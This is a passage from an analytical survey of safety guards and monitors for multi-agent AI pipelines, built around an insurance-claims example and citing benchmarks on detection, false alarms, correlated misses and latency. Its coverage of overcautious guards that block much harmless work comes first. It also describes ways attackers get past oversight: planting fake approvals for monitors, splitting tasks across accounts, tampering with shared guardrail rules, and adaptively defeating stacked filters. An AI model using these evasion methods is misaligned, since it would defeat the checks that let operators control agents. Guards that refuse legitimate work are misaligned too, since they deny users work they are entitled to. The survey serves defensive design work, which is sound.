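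To train them, the researchers generated runs in which an agent meets a risk and either handles it safely or goes ahead and causes harm. GPT-5.4 wrote a step-by-step explanation of each verdict, and a selection method kept the roughly 1,000 most useful examples. The finished guard reads every action and tool result, and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short analysis and labels the run unsafe if any step was unsafe. It can also identify where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what kind of harm followed.

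On ATBench, a set of 1,000 recorded runs, the standard 4-billion-parameter version of AgentDoG caught 80% of the unsafe runs. GPT-5.4 caught 87%, while Llama Guard 3, a model designed to classify prompts and replies, caught 4%. But the published figures imply that AgentDoG also flagged about 35% of the safe runs, and GPT-5.4 about 40%. ATBench also favors AgentDoG somewhat, because AgentDoG's training data came from an extended version of the method used to build the benchmark.

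Liu and colleagues then used AgentDoG as a live check on an OpenClaw agent. A proxy copies the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results into a structured record while the agent works normally. When the agent finishes, the system holds its reply while AgentDoG judges it together with the whole record. The user receives the reply only if the verdict is "safe".

The researchers put the check just before the reply for practical reasons. A long task may involve hundreds of tool calls, and checking after each one would slow the agent down. Agent toolkits also differ in where they let developers insert checks, but the popular ones all allow one there.

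The table shows how many unsafe replies still reached the user.

| Test set | No guard | Qwen3Guard 4B | Llama Guard 3 8B | AgentDoG 1.5 0.8B | AgentDoG 1.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawSafety (harmful financial actions) | 9 of 16 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| AgentHazard (leaks of hidden prompts and tool details) | 109 of 260 | 109 | 109 | 76 | 70 |
| CIK-Bench (leaks of private content, unsafe drafts) | 33 of 35 | 32 | 14 | 30 | 15 |

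AgentDoG has a clear advantage only on AgentHazard, where the other guards stopped nothing. On the two smaller sets, Llama Guard did about as well as AgentDoG's 4B version. The guards differ in training and input format, so the comparison does not show how much seeing the whole run helps. It also omits how many harmless replies each guard blocked.

The choice of test cases matters more. Liu and colleagues included only cases where they judged that withholding the reply could still prevent the harm. They kept 35 from CIK-Bench because many of its attacks do their damage earlier, through tools. A ClawSafety case counts as unsafe if the final reply indicates that a harmful financial action is complete, so blocking the reply counts as a success even if the agent has already moved the money.

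In the claims pipeline, AgentDoG would run at point 10. Unlike an ordinary exit check, it could find the dishonest garage's hidden instruction in the record and withhold the letter. The transfer would already have gone through at point 7, but the insurer would learn of the fraud sooner and might ask its bank to recall the payment.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guard cannot undo earlier actions, and recommend adding checks before selected tool calls, limiting permissions and requiring human approval for high-risk actions. The insurer could also run the guard just before point 7, with the record of points 1 to 6. The guard would then have the evidence it needs before the money left the account, and would run once per payment instead of once per tool call.

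### When more context makes judging harder

A longer record gives a monitor more evidence, but also more irrelevant text. Pramod and colleagues cite earlier findings that split tasks are harder to recognize when harmless requests are mixed in, and that monitors often do better when they see less. The last row of their table is consistent with those findings, since the model that scored only extracted quotes caught nearly as many split tasks as the monitors that read everything, and its first flags were better timed.

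In a 2026 study by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland, an agent spread a hidden side task over several sets of code changes. Giving monitors more history was not enough, and only a monitor that kept a running account of suspicious developments caught the agent. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* likewise found that monitors with the full record still missed attacks if they could not recover the form that made the pieces recognizable.

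A judge that reads the whole record also reads text the attacker wrote. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), six people who knew exactly how a monitor worked attacked it for two months. Some planted fake approvals and fake classifier verdicts for the monitor to read. It caught this in 82% of 644 sessions and missed it in the rest. A check that reads only a payment order and a list of approved garages gives an attacker far less room to plant such text.

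### Tasks split across accounts and companies

A monitor can read a whole conversation and still see only part of the task. Brown and colleagues built an attack in which a weak model supervises stronger models in separate accounts, giving each a narrow job described as ordinary engineering. At modest false positive rates, a standard monitor caught almost every attack split up within one conversation, but only 20% of those spread across accounts.

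The proposed remedy looks for related activity across all users. The system gives each new request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

Brown and colleagues tested this by hiding attacks in ordinary traffic and counting an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks, compared with 55% for a standard monitor at the same false positive rate. With ten harmless conversations per harmful one, it caught 81% to 87%. Real services probably have a much larger share of harmless traffic. The researchers say the new monitor's advantage narrows as that share grows, and that a determined attacker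 can still hide the connections.

Grouping accounts does not help if the attacker does part of the task with another company's model. Anthropic notes in its espionage report that it can see only how people use Claude. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adds that a provider has no control over an open model once attackers run it themselves. In Jones and colleagues' test, even a complete record of what the attacker asked Claude would have shown only requests for secure programs.

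This limit affects companies that sell access to models more than companies that build pipelines. The insurer can record all ten crossings in its own pipeline, apart from what happens inside rented services. The model's provider may see only the calls to its model, so it would not know whether a payment followed.

### How much context each harm requires

A check needs context beyond the current step when an honest task could contain exactly the same step. How much context it needs varies widely among the harms in the claims pipeline.

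| Harm | What a check has to see |
|---|---|
| A request for help forging an invoice | The request |
| A transfer to a garage that is not on the approved list | The transfer order and the list |
| Another customer's details in a letter | The letter and the claimant's own records |
| Unnecessary medical details in a handoff | The message and the next model's task |
| A forbidden answer in substitute words | The answer and the conversation before it |
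| A payment based on a false pre-approval | The transfer order and the source of the approval |
| Theft through a series of routine requests | The history of the account |
| A fraud spread over many accounts | The histories of all of them |

A local check can handle the first three rows, and the fourth if the software tells it what the next model needs to do. The other rows require information about earlier events, but not always a model that reads the full record. To stop the thief, the insurer could store the date each customer's bank details last changed and have ordinary software hold any payment for a week after a change. That rule works only against a pattern the insurer has foreseen. To catch combinations it hasn't foreseen, the insurer would need a monitor that reads the account's history before the payment tool runs.

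## What happens when the checker itself fails?

The experiments described so far tested checks running normally with unaltered rules. In a deployed system, the checker may crash, or an attacker may change its rules, take over its software or cause it to block legitimate work. These failures do the most damage when everything depends on one checker, so suppose the insurer sends all ten crossings through a single gateway.

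### Stop the traffic or let it through?

If the gateway stops responding, the pipeline can fail open, letting traffic continue unchecked, or fail closed, stopping traffic. Failing open keeps claims moving, but an attacker who can overload the gateway can turn off every check at once. The same overload halts the business if the pipeline fails closed, though the money stays protected. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults supports failing closed. They argued that a system should refuse access unless it has a reason to grant it, because people soon notice a wrongful refusal but may miss a wrongful approval.

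Replacing the gateway with separate checks might not reduce downtime. A gateway that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year. If ten separate checks were each that reliable, failed independently and failed closed, a claim could get through only when all ten were working. That would be about 99.0% of the time (0.999^10), so claims would stop for about 87 hours a year. Separate checks do better if they fail open, because one outage usually leaves the other nine running.

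The insurer can use different policies at different points. The transfer at point 7 should fail closed, and the order can wait in a queue. If the check on web pages at point 4 is down, the later models can keep working on the claim, as long as the software marks the page as unchecked and holds the payment until the check has run on the page.

Systems that rely on human approval also need a policy for when no reviewer is available. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes approval systems that carry out a request automatically if nobody answers in time. With a two-hour limit, an attacker could submit a request after reviewers leave on Friday and have it carried out before they return on Monday. The paper recommends that a timeout reject the request or pass it to another reviewer.

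A company can make outages less likely by running copies of its checker on many machines, as Uber does with the classifier that checks its customer-facing agents. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how this classifier reads each user request before it reaches the agent and each response before it reaches the user. The software sends requests only to healthy machines in the same region, so one broken machine reduces capacity without stopping the service. If a whole region fails, applications can switch to another.

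A check can also be running but unable to process a particular item. Uber's system rejects prompts that are too long for its classifier, which make up 2.1% of production traffic. Uber reports wrongly blocking less than 1% of legitimate requests, so if an application treats every overlong prompt as a refusal, it turns away more traffic for length than the classifier blocks by mistake.

### One change that weakens every agent

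When agents share one set of rules, an attacker has to change only that set to affect all of them. Nguyen and colleagues describe this risk for NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding safety checks to AI applications. In their scenario, a company keeps its rules in shared configuration files, and one rule requires a manager to approve any refund above $500. An attacker who gains access to the files raises the limit to $50,000, and every agent that uses the files starts paying refunds of up to that amount without approval.

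Monitoring may not reveal the change because all the agents behave in the same new way. Comparing them with one another shows nothing unusual, and the change looks like an ordinary update. The insurer could regularly send known attacks through the live gateway to check that it still blocks them.

This is a threat analysis, not a report of an incident. Nguyen and colleagues used an AI model to generate about 1,700 possible threats, then had a specialist review them. Some details are questionable. For example, they suggest that an attacker could lower a detector's confidence threshold from 0.90 to 0.50 to make it worse at catching jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules. Most detectors would flag more attempts at a lower threshold, not fewer. The refund example is sound, though, and it doesn't require a weakness in any AI model.

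Giving each agent its own rules limits the damage from tampering, but separate checks can miss an attack spread over many agents. Nguyen and colleagues imagine an attacker who divides 100 jailbreak attempts among 45 agents. Each agent's check records only two or three, which may be too few to trigger an alarm. The insurer can avoid this problem by collecting the logs in one place, even if its teams keep separate rules.

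### Malicious code in a gateway package

An attacker can also target the gateway's own software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a gateway that companies use to route calls to AI models, to PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages, on March 24, 2026. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, but LiteLLM warned that anyone who had installed the package without specifying a version during a period of more than five hours that day might be affected.

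The malicious code searched computers for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, then sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's. FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the problem to PyPI, found that one version contained a file that ran automatically. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, traces the attack to an access token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used on its software.

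LiteLLM does not report that the code altered any safety checks. But stolen credentials can be enough to bypass a gateway. If the insurer's gateway held the password for the payment service, an attacker who stole it might be able to order transfers directly, and the gateway would have no record of them. The payment service could reduce this risk by accepting orders only from the gateway's network address.

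LiteLLM's official gateway image, a ready-made copy of the software, was unaffected because it used fixed versions of its components, so the incident is not a simple argument against central gateways. Developers who had never chosen LiteLLM were also at risk, because other agent tools installed it automatically. Separating checks helps only if they do not share the vulnerable component. If the insurer ran ten separate checks that all depended on the same package, a malicious update could compromise all ten.

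*Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can combine faults in different layers of a compound AI pipeline into a single attack, and so may not need one flaw that defeats the whole system.

### Attacks that trigger false alarms

An attacker may want a check to block something harmless. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that make a safeguard reject legitimate requests, so that users lose access to the service. The attacker can plant text that gets added to the user's prompts or corrupt the safeguard's training data. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) extends the idea to guard models that check images as well as text, and notes that earlier research on protecting such models focused on harmful content that gets through.

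In the claims pipeline, a rival garage could post a review on an honest garage's web page containing text that looks like a prompt injection. The check at point 4 would correctly detect the text, but if it then stopped the run, nobody who used the honest garage would get paid. Xiao and colleagues' recovery step, which removes only the harmful part, would avoid this. A gateway that responds to repeated alarms by blocking the source would make the rival's attack more effective.

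Sending every alarm to a person gives attackers another target. Nguyen and colleagues warn that reviewers who face too many requests start approving them without looking, and that an attacker can wait for a busy period to submit a dangerous request. Many false alarms could create that busy period. The insurer could limit the damage by grouping alarms from the same source and putting large payments in a separate queue.

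### Correcting every agent at once

A shared rule set also lets a company fix a mistake everywhere at once, which is the main reply to the worry about tampering. Uber keeps its rules in a central registry. Each agent has its own allowlist of the requests it is meant to handle, and all agents share a blocklist of known attack patterns. Pal and colleagues write that "a signature added once is enforced everywhere". If the insurer discovered the hidden-text trick on one garage's page, it could update the checks for all its agents without waiting for each team to act.

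Rules that are maintained separately tend to diverge as teams fix different problems at different times. Pal and colleagues say that independent guardrails quickly become hard to manage as the number of agents grows. Their claim comes from experience running the system, not from measuring how fast rules diverge.

Uber's procedures also make tampering harder. When a team prepares a new policy, the system copies the rules into a fixed snapshot, so later edits to the original do not change what is running. The team tests the snapshot on ordinary requests, known attacks and samples of real traffic, and a person must approve it. The new policy first runs in "shadow mode", where its decisions have no effect, and then on a limited share of traffic. If it performs badly, the team keeps or restores the previous snapshot.

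These precautions slow the quick corrections that make a shared rule set attractive. The insurer could use a faster process for adding an attack pattern than for removing one, since a bad removal lets attacks through and a bad addition mostly causes false alarms. Additions would still need some testing, because an attacker could add a pattern that matches every claim.

A central registry can store different rules for each agent. Pal and colleagues tested their method on agents for office work, Slack, banking and travel. A blocklist alone caught 87% of attacks but only 15% of requests outside the agent's job, such as asking a travel agent to transfer money. A refined allowlist for each agent caught 97% of attacks and 94% of requests outside the agent's job. Adding the blocklist raised attack detection to 99%, but it also raised the share of legitimate messages wrongly blocked from 3.6% to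 8.2%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the rules specific to each agent.

### Why two checks can miss the same attack

A second check helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. Uber uses the same model to check both requests and responses, which is easier to maintain, but a weakness in that model could affect both checks.

Suppose two checks read the same item and each misses a share *m* of attacks. If their misses are independent, they both miss *m*² of the attacks. If their misses have a correlation of *r*, the share that gets past both is

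*m*² + *r* · *m*(1 − *m*).

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If each check scores 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the covariance of the two scores is the share of attacks that both miss, minus *m*². Each score has variance *m*(1 − *m*). Because the variances are equal, the correlation is the covariance divided by *m*(1 − *m*), and rearranging gives the formula. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives a general version for checks with different miss rates.

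| Correlation | Both miss, if each misses 20% | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 (same classifier on the same text) | 20% | 10% | 1% |

Assuming that checks fail independently causes larger relative errors when each check misses fewer attacks. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, two checks that each miss 20% of attacks let through three times as many as independent checks would, and two that each miss 1% let through about 50 times as many.

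Two checks' misses can be correlated even if neither check was copied from the other, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose half of all attacks are easy and both checks catch all of them. The other half are hard, and each check independently misses 40% of them. Each check then misses 20% of all attacks, and 8% get past both (half of 40% × 40%). This is twice the product of their overall miss rates, 4%, and corresponds to a correlation of 0.25.

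### How far real checks share blind spots

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different checks miss the same dangerous actions. It tested them on 1,119 proposed agent actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. One check used 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action. The others were language models that judged each action. The table shows results for the rules and three Claude models, counting a referral to a person as a catch.

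| Checks | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 10.5% and 17.0% | 1.8% | 7.7% |
| Opus and Sonnet | 10.5% and 17.0% | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Rules and Haiku | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Rules and Sonnet | 13.4% and 17.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

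Adding Opus's check to Haiku's cut the misses by about half. If their misses had been independent, it would have cut them by about nine-tenths. The formula above gives a correlation of about 0.43 between their misses. Pairing either model with the rules worked much better than pairing the two models, even though the rules alone missed more actions than either model alone.

Using a second model from another company helped little. If referrals to a person count as misses, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% of the dangerous actions and Haiku missed 13.6%. The two together missed 5.5%, compared with about 1.3% if their misses had been independent. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 actions to a person, so its miss rate would fall to 1.4% if someone reviewed all those referrals and stopped the actions, but would stay at 9.8% if nobody reviewed them.

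A check can also improve without making the whole system safer. Yang added rules for cloud services to the original set, which cut the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals as misses. But when combined with any three of the four language models, the new rules caught no dangerous action that the old rules and the same models had missed. An insurer choosing a second check should therefore run both checks on the same attacks and count how many get past both.

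These results do not prove that rules and models fail independently. Yang's formal test for independence was inconclusive, and most of the actions came from collections that the developers had used to tune or correct the rules. On a separate collection about cloud systems and similar topics, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions. The evaluation also didn't include an attacker who adapted to the checks, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

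The reasons for the shared misses are also uncertain. Yang could attribute between 32% and 62% of the models' excess shared misses to the difficulty of the cases, depending on the method. Training may explain some of the rest. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for guard models, found that performance varied widely by type of harm. On Instagram content, the models' average F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. These averages do not show whether the models missed the same posts, but they suggest that a second guard model may be weak in the same areas as the first.

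Language can create a shared gap as well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Telugu, an Indian language, written in an alphabet other than its own. If neither the input check nor the output check works on such text, the second check adds no protection. A company that tested both only in English would not discover the problem.

Individual published miss rates can also be misleading. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guard models. Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 85.3% of the full test set but only 33.8% of new prompts not taken from public datasets. Using a benchmark's miss rate in the formula could therefore give a very optimistic answer, even with the correct correlation.

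### When seven safeguards do little better than one

A determined attacker can adapt the attack to each layer. In FAR.AI's STACK study (2025), researchers defeated a series of filters one stage at a time. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested how much extra layers help against an attacker who adapts to the defenses. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old open model, and searched automatically for prompts that would get it to answer 100 harmful requests.

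Without safeguards, the attack succeeded on 74% of the requests. A guard model alone reduced this to 3.0%, and all seven safeguards together reduced it to 2.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. None of the four pairs tested without the guard model stopped more attacks than its stronger member did alone.

Combining six safeguards, without the guard model, reduced attack success to 57%, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. When tested separately, all six failed on the same 47% of requests, so those tests suggested a lower attack success rate for the combination than it actually had.

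These figures depend on the attack as well as the safeguards. Under a different kind of automated attack, the guard model let through 19% instead of 3%. A second safeguard might help more against such an attack, but only if it catches prompts that the guard model misses.

The extra safeguards also blocked many harmless prompts. With the guard model alone, 26% of harmless test prompts went unanswered, including some that Vicuna itself refused. With all seven safeguards, 83% went unanswered. Some of those prompts had passed every safeguard individually and were blocked only when all seven ran together.

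## What does checking every call cost?

Most pipelines should block far fewer harmless requests than Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards did, but every added check takes time and computing power and could interrupt legitimate work.

### How false alarms add up

The formula for the thief's three requests also gives the risk of a false alarm during a harmless run. If each check wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless items and the checks err independently, the run passes all *n* of them with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one interruption is

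1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| False positive rate of each check | 10 checks | 15 checks | 48 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 4.7% | 9.5% |
| 0.4% | 3.9% | 5.8% | 17.5% | 33.0% |
| 2.3% | 20.8% | 29.5% | 67.3% | 90.2% |

A check that wrongly flags 0.4% of items would interrupt about 4% of honest claims over the insurer's usual 10 crossings, and 17.5% over the 48 crossings needed when the insurer opens twenty web pages. To keep interruptions below 1% with 48 crossings, each check would need a false positive rate of about 0.02%.

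Paul and Nandy report the 2.3% false-alarm rate for the classifier that looks for hidden instructions in their six-agent pipeline. Their example workflow passes 15 messages between agents. If the rate applies to each message independently, about 30% of harmless runs would set off at least one false alarm, but they do not report the actual share.

Checks on the same run rarely err independently. *E-valuator* (2025), a paper on judging agents step by step, notes that a checker's scores along a run are generally not independent samples. If each of 15 checks is set off by 2.3% of runs, the total share of runs interrupted could range from 2.3%, if the same runs set off every check, to 34.5%, if no run set off more than one. Independent errors would interrupt 29.5% of runs, which is close to the maximum.

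Dependence also affects whose claims get flagged. Suppose 10% of claims contain unusual wording that each check flags 23% of the time, and the checks never flag the rest. The average rate is still 2.3% per check, but 15 checks flag only 9.8% of claims at least once. These include 98% of the unusually worded claims, so a customer who writes in that style would hardly ever submit a claim that no check flags.

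A developer who measures false alarms over whole runs doesn't have to guess how much the checks depend on one another. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, count a harmless run as a false alarm if any step triggers the monitor, and set the alarm threshold to limit the share of harmless runs that do. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, do this for a small guard model that scores each action before the agent takes it. They record the highest score in each harmless run and set the threshold so that only the chosen share of runs reach it. With 99 harmless runs and a target of 5%, they would use the 95th lowest of the 99 recorded scores.

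The method works only if future runs resemble the ones used to set the thresholds. Lin and colleagues set their thresholds on one benchmark, where the guard interrupted 3.7% of harmless test runs. With the same thresholds, it interrupted 9.8%, 13.6% and 29.4% on three other benchmarks.

### What happens after an alarm

When an alarm ends the run, the whole task is lost. With a false-alarm rate of 2.3% per message and 15 messages per run, the insurer would lose about 30% of its honest runs. If the sending model could instead rewrite a blocked message, and the new version had its own independent 2.3% risk of a false alarm, only about 0.8% of runs would end because of two false alarms in a row. The rewrites would add about one extra attempt for every three runs.

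The second attempt has to differ from the first, because a classifier will usually flag the same text again. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, the guard returns a short explanation and the agent proposes a revised action. If the guard approves no proposal within a fixed number of attempts, the run counts as a failure.

A third option is to discard only the suspect text. OpenAI's toolkit lets a tool check replace one tool result with a rejection message while the run continues. This disrupts the work less than stopping the run, but a false alarm leaves a gap in the data. If the check wrongly discards the garage's price list, the assessment model may estimate a price and pass it on as if it came from the list.

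*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a guard's feedback can help agents complete their tasks. Its guard, Tri-Guard, checks each planned action and returns "proceed", "refuse" or "update". An "update" verdict includes an explanation, which the agent uses to revise its plan before another check. The study ran Tri-Guard in the same system as TS-Guard, an earlier guard that classifies each step as safe or unsafe. The table shows each guard's results, averaged over four agents facing instructions injected into tool results.

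| Guard | Successful attacks | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 41.5% |
| TS-Guard (safe or unsafe) | 4.0% | 24.2% |
| Tri-Guard (proceed, refuse or update) | 7.8% | 72.7% |

Tri-Guard let through slightly more attacks than the other guard but saved three times as many tasks. The two guards also had different training, so the third verdict may not explain the whole difference.

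Repair takes more guard calls than blocking. In the household tests by Xiao and colleagues, a guard that only blocked needed 1.0 to 8.8 calls per task, depending on the hazard, while the version that repaired the problem needed 10.0 to 15.7. Blocking needed fewer calls largely because it stopped the work and left nearly all the chores unfinished. Calls per task are therefore a poor measure of efficiency unless the tasks get done.

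Telling the agent why the guard intervened also reduced the number of guard calls. When Xiao and colleagues removed the guidance that discourages an agent from repeating a hazardous action, the planning-backdoor attack triggered 7.8 repairs per task instead of one, and guard calls rose from 12.1 to 40.9.

A guard that raises false alarms can still be worthwhile when the unguarded agent often misbehaves. In *AgentGuard* (2026), a guard for the coding agent Claude Code wrongly refused in 19.3% of 300 runs, and the agent completed 42% of harmless tasks, down from 49%. But abnormal behavior fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share of all tasks completed successfully rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. An insurer whose pipeline is seldom attacked would gain much less from the same guard and would still have to deal with its wrong refusals.

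### Milliseconds or minutes

Paul and Nandy's checks add 225 milliseconds, or 4.7%, to a run that otherwise lasts 4.8 seconds. The run has 15 messages, and each takes 3 milliseconds to sign and 12 to sanitize. Limiting each agent's tools adds no time during the run, and the anomaly detector runs separately without delaying messages. The 225 milliseconds cover only messages between agents. The sanitizer also has to screen tool results, where it helped most, so the full delay is probably somewhat longer.

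Other guards take far longer per call. Lin and colleagues timed seven of them on four benchmarks. The last two columns below show each guard's average time multiplied by the insurer's crossings, assuming each check finishes before the next step begins.

| Guard | Average time per call | 10 crossings | 48 crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamGuard | 0.025 s | 0.3 s | 1.2 s |
| TRACES | 0.08 s | 0.8 s | 4 s |
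| PolicyGuard | 0.09 s | 0.9 s | 4 s |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.22 s | 2 s | 11 s |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 1.1 s | 11 s | 51 s |
| GuardAgent | 6.3 s | 63 s | 5 min |
| SafePred | 10.6 s | 106 s | 8.5 min |

The slow guards use a language model to reason about each action, while DreamGuard updates a compact numerical summary of the run. DreamGuard also had a better F1 score than the slower GuardAgent and SafePred on all four benchmarks, though it is Lin and colleagues' own design.

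Where a guard is placed also affects its cost. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six guards on an agent that controls a simulated household robot. Some guards read the user's instruction before the agent plans, some read the finished plan, and some check every action. The researchers gave the agent 300 safe tasks and, separately, harmful instructions disguised with five kinds of attack. These are the results for text-only guards with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent.

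| Guard | What it checks | Safe tasks interrupted | Attacks that caused harm | Run time on safe tasks (unguarded = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0% | 41.9% | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Instruction | 2.7% | 17.7% | Between 1 and 2.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Plan | 18.4% | 20.2% | 0.91 |
| MADRA | Instruction | 5.7% | 24.6% | 4.7 |
| RoboGuard | Plan | 3.3% | 23.7% | 15.1 |
| AgentSpec | Each action | 3.7% | 31.6% | Slightly above 1 |
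| RoboSafe | Each action | 74.9% | 15.1% | 20.4 |

Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2.68% of safe tasks when it read the instruction and 18.39% when it read the plan. Wang and colleagues suggest that the verbs in a detailed plan look riskier out of context. A developer who reuses an input classifier at every later step of a pipeline cannot assume that its false positive rate will stay the same.

Reading the plan didn't stop more attacks either, but every attack in this benchmark came through the user's instruction, so the comparison doesn't show how checks at the two positions would handle an injection from a web page. A check on the instruction could not catch that kind of attack.

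Runs that a guard blocks end early and lower the average run time, so Llama Guard's run time of 0.91 doesn't necessarily mean that it saves time. Measuring the guards' own processing time avoids this problem. In the tests with GPT-4o as the agent, AgentSpec's fixed rules took almost no time per task, the trained classifiers took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds, and the three designs that consult a general-purpose language model took 7.6 to 22.8 seconds.

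AgentSpec and RoboSafe both check every action, but AgentSpec interrupted 3.7% of safe tasks and RoboSafe interrupted 74.9%. If each check independently had a 13% chance of wrongly flagging a safe action, that would be enough to produce RoboSafe's figure over ten actions. Precise rules can make frequent checks compatible with few interruptions, although AgentSpec's rules also prevented the least harm.

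### A cheap filter before an expensive judge

A developer can save time by running a check that uses little compute on every call, and a more demanding check only when needed. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), this approach builds on a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, whose first layer used little compute and quickly rejected most negative examples. Anthropic's Claude Code uses a two-stage classifier of this kind.

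Suppose the insurer's filter flags 10% of harmless items, and a judge wrongly confirms 4% of those. The pair then interrupts only 0.4% of harmless items, and the judge reads about a tenth of the traffic. But the judge never reads what the filter clears, so if the filter misses 14% of attacks and the judge misses 5% of the rest, about 18% of attacks get through.

Xiao and colleagues' filter uses simple conditions to decide whether the guard agent should check a stage. Removing the filter raised the number of guard calls per task from 10–16 to 25–37. No hazard succeeded in these tests with or without the filter, but an attack that its conditions don't cover would never reach the guard agent.

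A filter's catch rate can also overstate its usefulness. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran et al., 2026) tested a guard with 847 text patterns on coding agents that go beyond their assigned task. The guard caught 86% of the bad runs, but more than three-quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. In a two-stage system, the judge would rightly dismiss such an alert, and would get a second chance to catch the run only if another pattern matched the harmful step.

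The developer also has to decide which cases the judge should see. A common method is to send it items that score close to the filter's threshold. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) shows that a wider margin adds running time but misses fewer unsafe items, and that the right width depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, a margin of 0.05 sends the judge items that score from 0.10 to 0.20. A margin of 0.15 sends it everything from 0 to 0.30, including the items that look safest, and the judge then takes up most of the running time.

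The judge may not help with an item whose score is close to the threshold, because it may get that item wrong too. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a second small model to predict how much the judge would improve on the initial score. The method can guarantee, with a chosen probability, a limit on cost or a level of safety performance.

Some signals are too weak to replace a separate checker. Schirmer and colleagues tried to detect wrong answers to mathematics problems from the answering model's confidence in each word, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain. With false alarms limited to about 30%, this method detected around half of the wrong answers, while a separate checking model detected more than 90%.

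### Checking fewer steps, or checking in parallel

The insurer could check only consequential actions. OpenAI suggests pausing for approval before side effects such as cancellations, edits and shell commands. With one check at point 7, a 0.4% false positive rate interrupts 0.4% of honest claims instead of 4%. *AgentDoG 1.5* also checks once, before the reply, to limit delay.

Checking fewer calls leaves less evidence about where a payment order came from and can miss steps that only seem minor, such as a page request that carries private data out of the company. Checking late also wastes work. In the GPT-4o tests, runs in which Llama Guard stopped an attack took 2% to 6% of the unguarded time when it checked the instruction, and 30% to 88% when it checked the plan.

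Running checks in parallel shortens the delay. If three checks examine the same item at once, the pipeline waits for the slowest one instead of all three in turn. The computing bill and the number of false alarms stay the same because all three checks still run.

Running a check alongside the agent, as OpenAI's toolkit does by default, saves more time, but the result may come too late. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) warns of the same problem with agents that observe, reason and act at the same time. Even when the check finishes in time, an alarm means discarding the work the agent did while the check ran.

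The insurer can limit that risk by letting the models read and calculate while checks are pending, but holding any action that affects the outside world until the checks finish. A check on the garage's web page could run while the assessment model works out the amount owed. If the assessment takes three seconds and the check takes one, the check adds no delay, and the software still has the verdict before it releases the payment. The check on the page request at point 3 must finish before the request is sent, because sending it could leak data immediately.

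## What can be enforced without detecting the attack?

A classifier can stop only the attacks it recognizes, and even good classifiers miss some. A developer can instead assume that an attacker will sometimes take control of a model, and limit what that model can do. On this view, where the filters are placed matters less than which tools, credentials and data each model can access.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defenses depend on current language models. They propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, nothing in that text should be able to trigger a harmful action. They accept that an agent built this way cannot carry out arbitrary tasks.

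Researchers can test such limits without writing a prompt injection that persuades the model. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), a study of delegation between agents, the test software inserts the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate call, as if the model were fully compromised. The outcome then depends mainly on the limits and very little on how well the model resists manipulation.

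### Keeping the payment credential from the web reader

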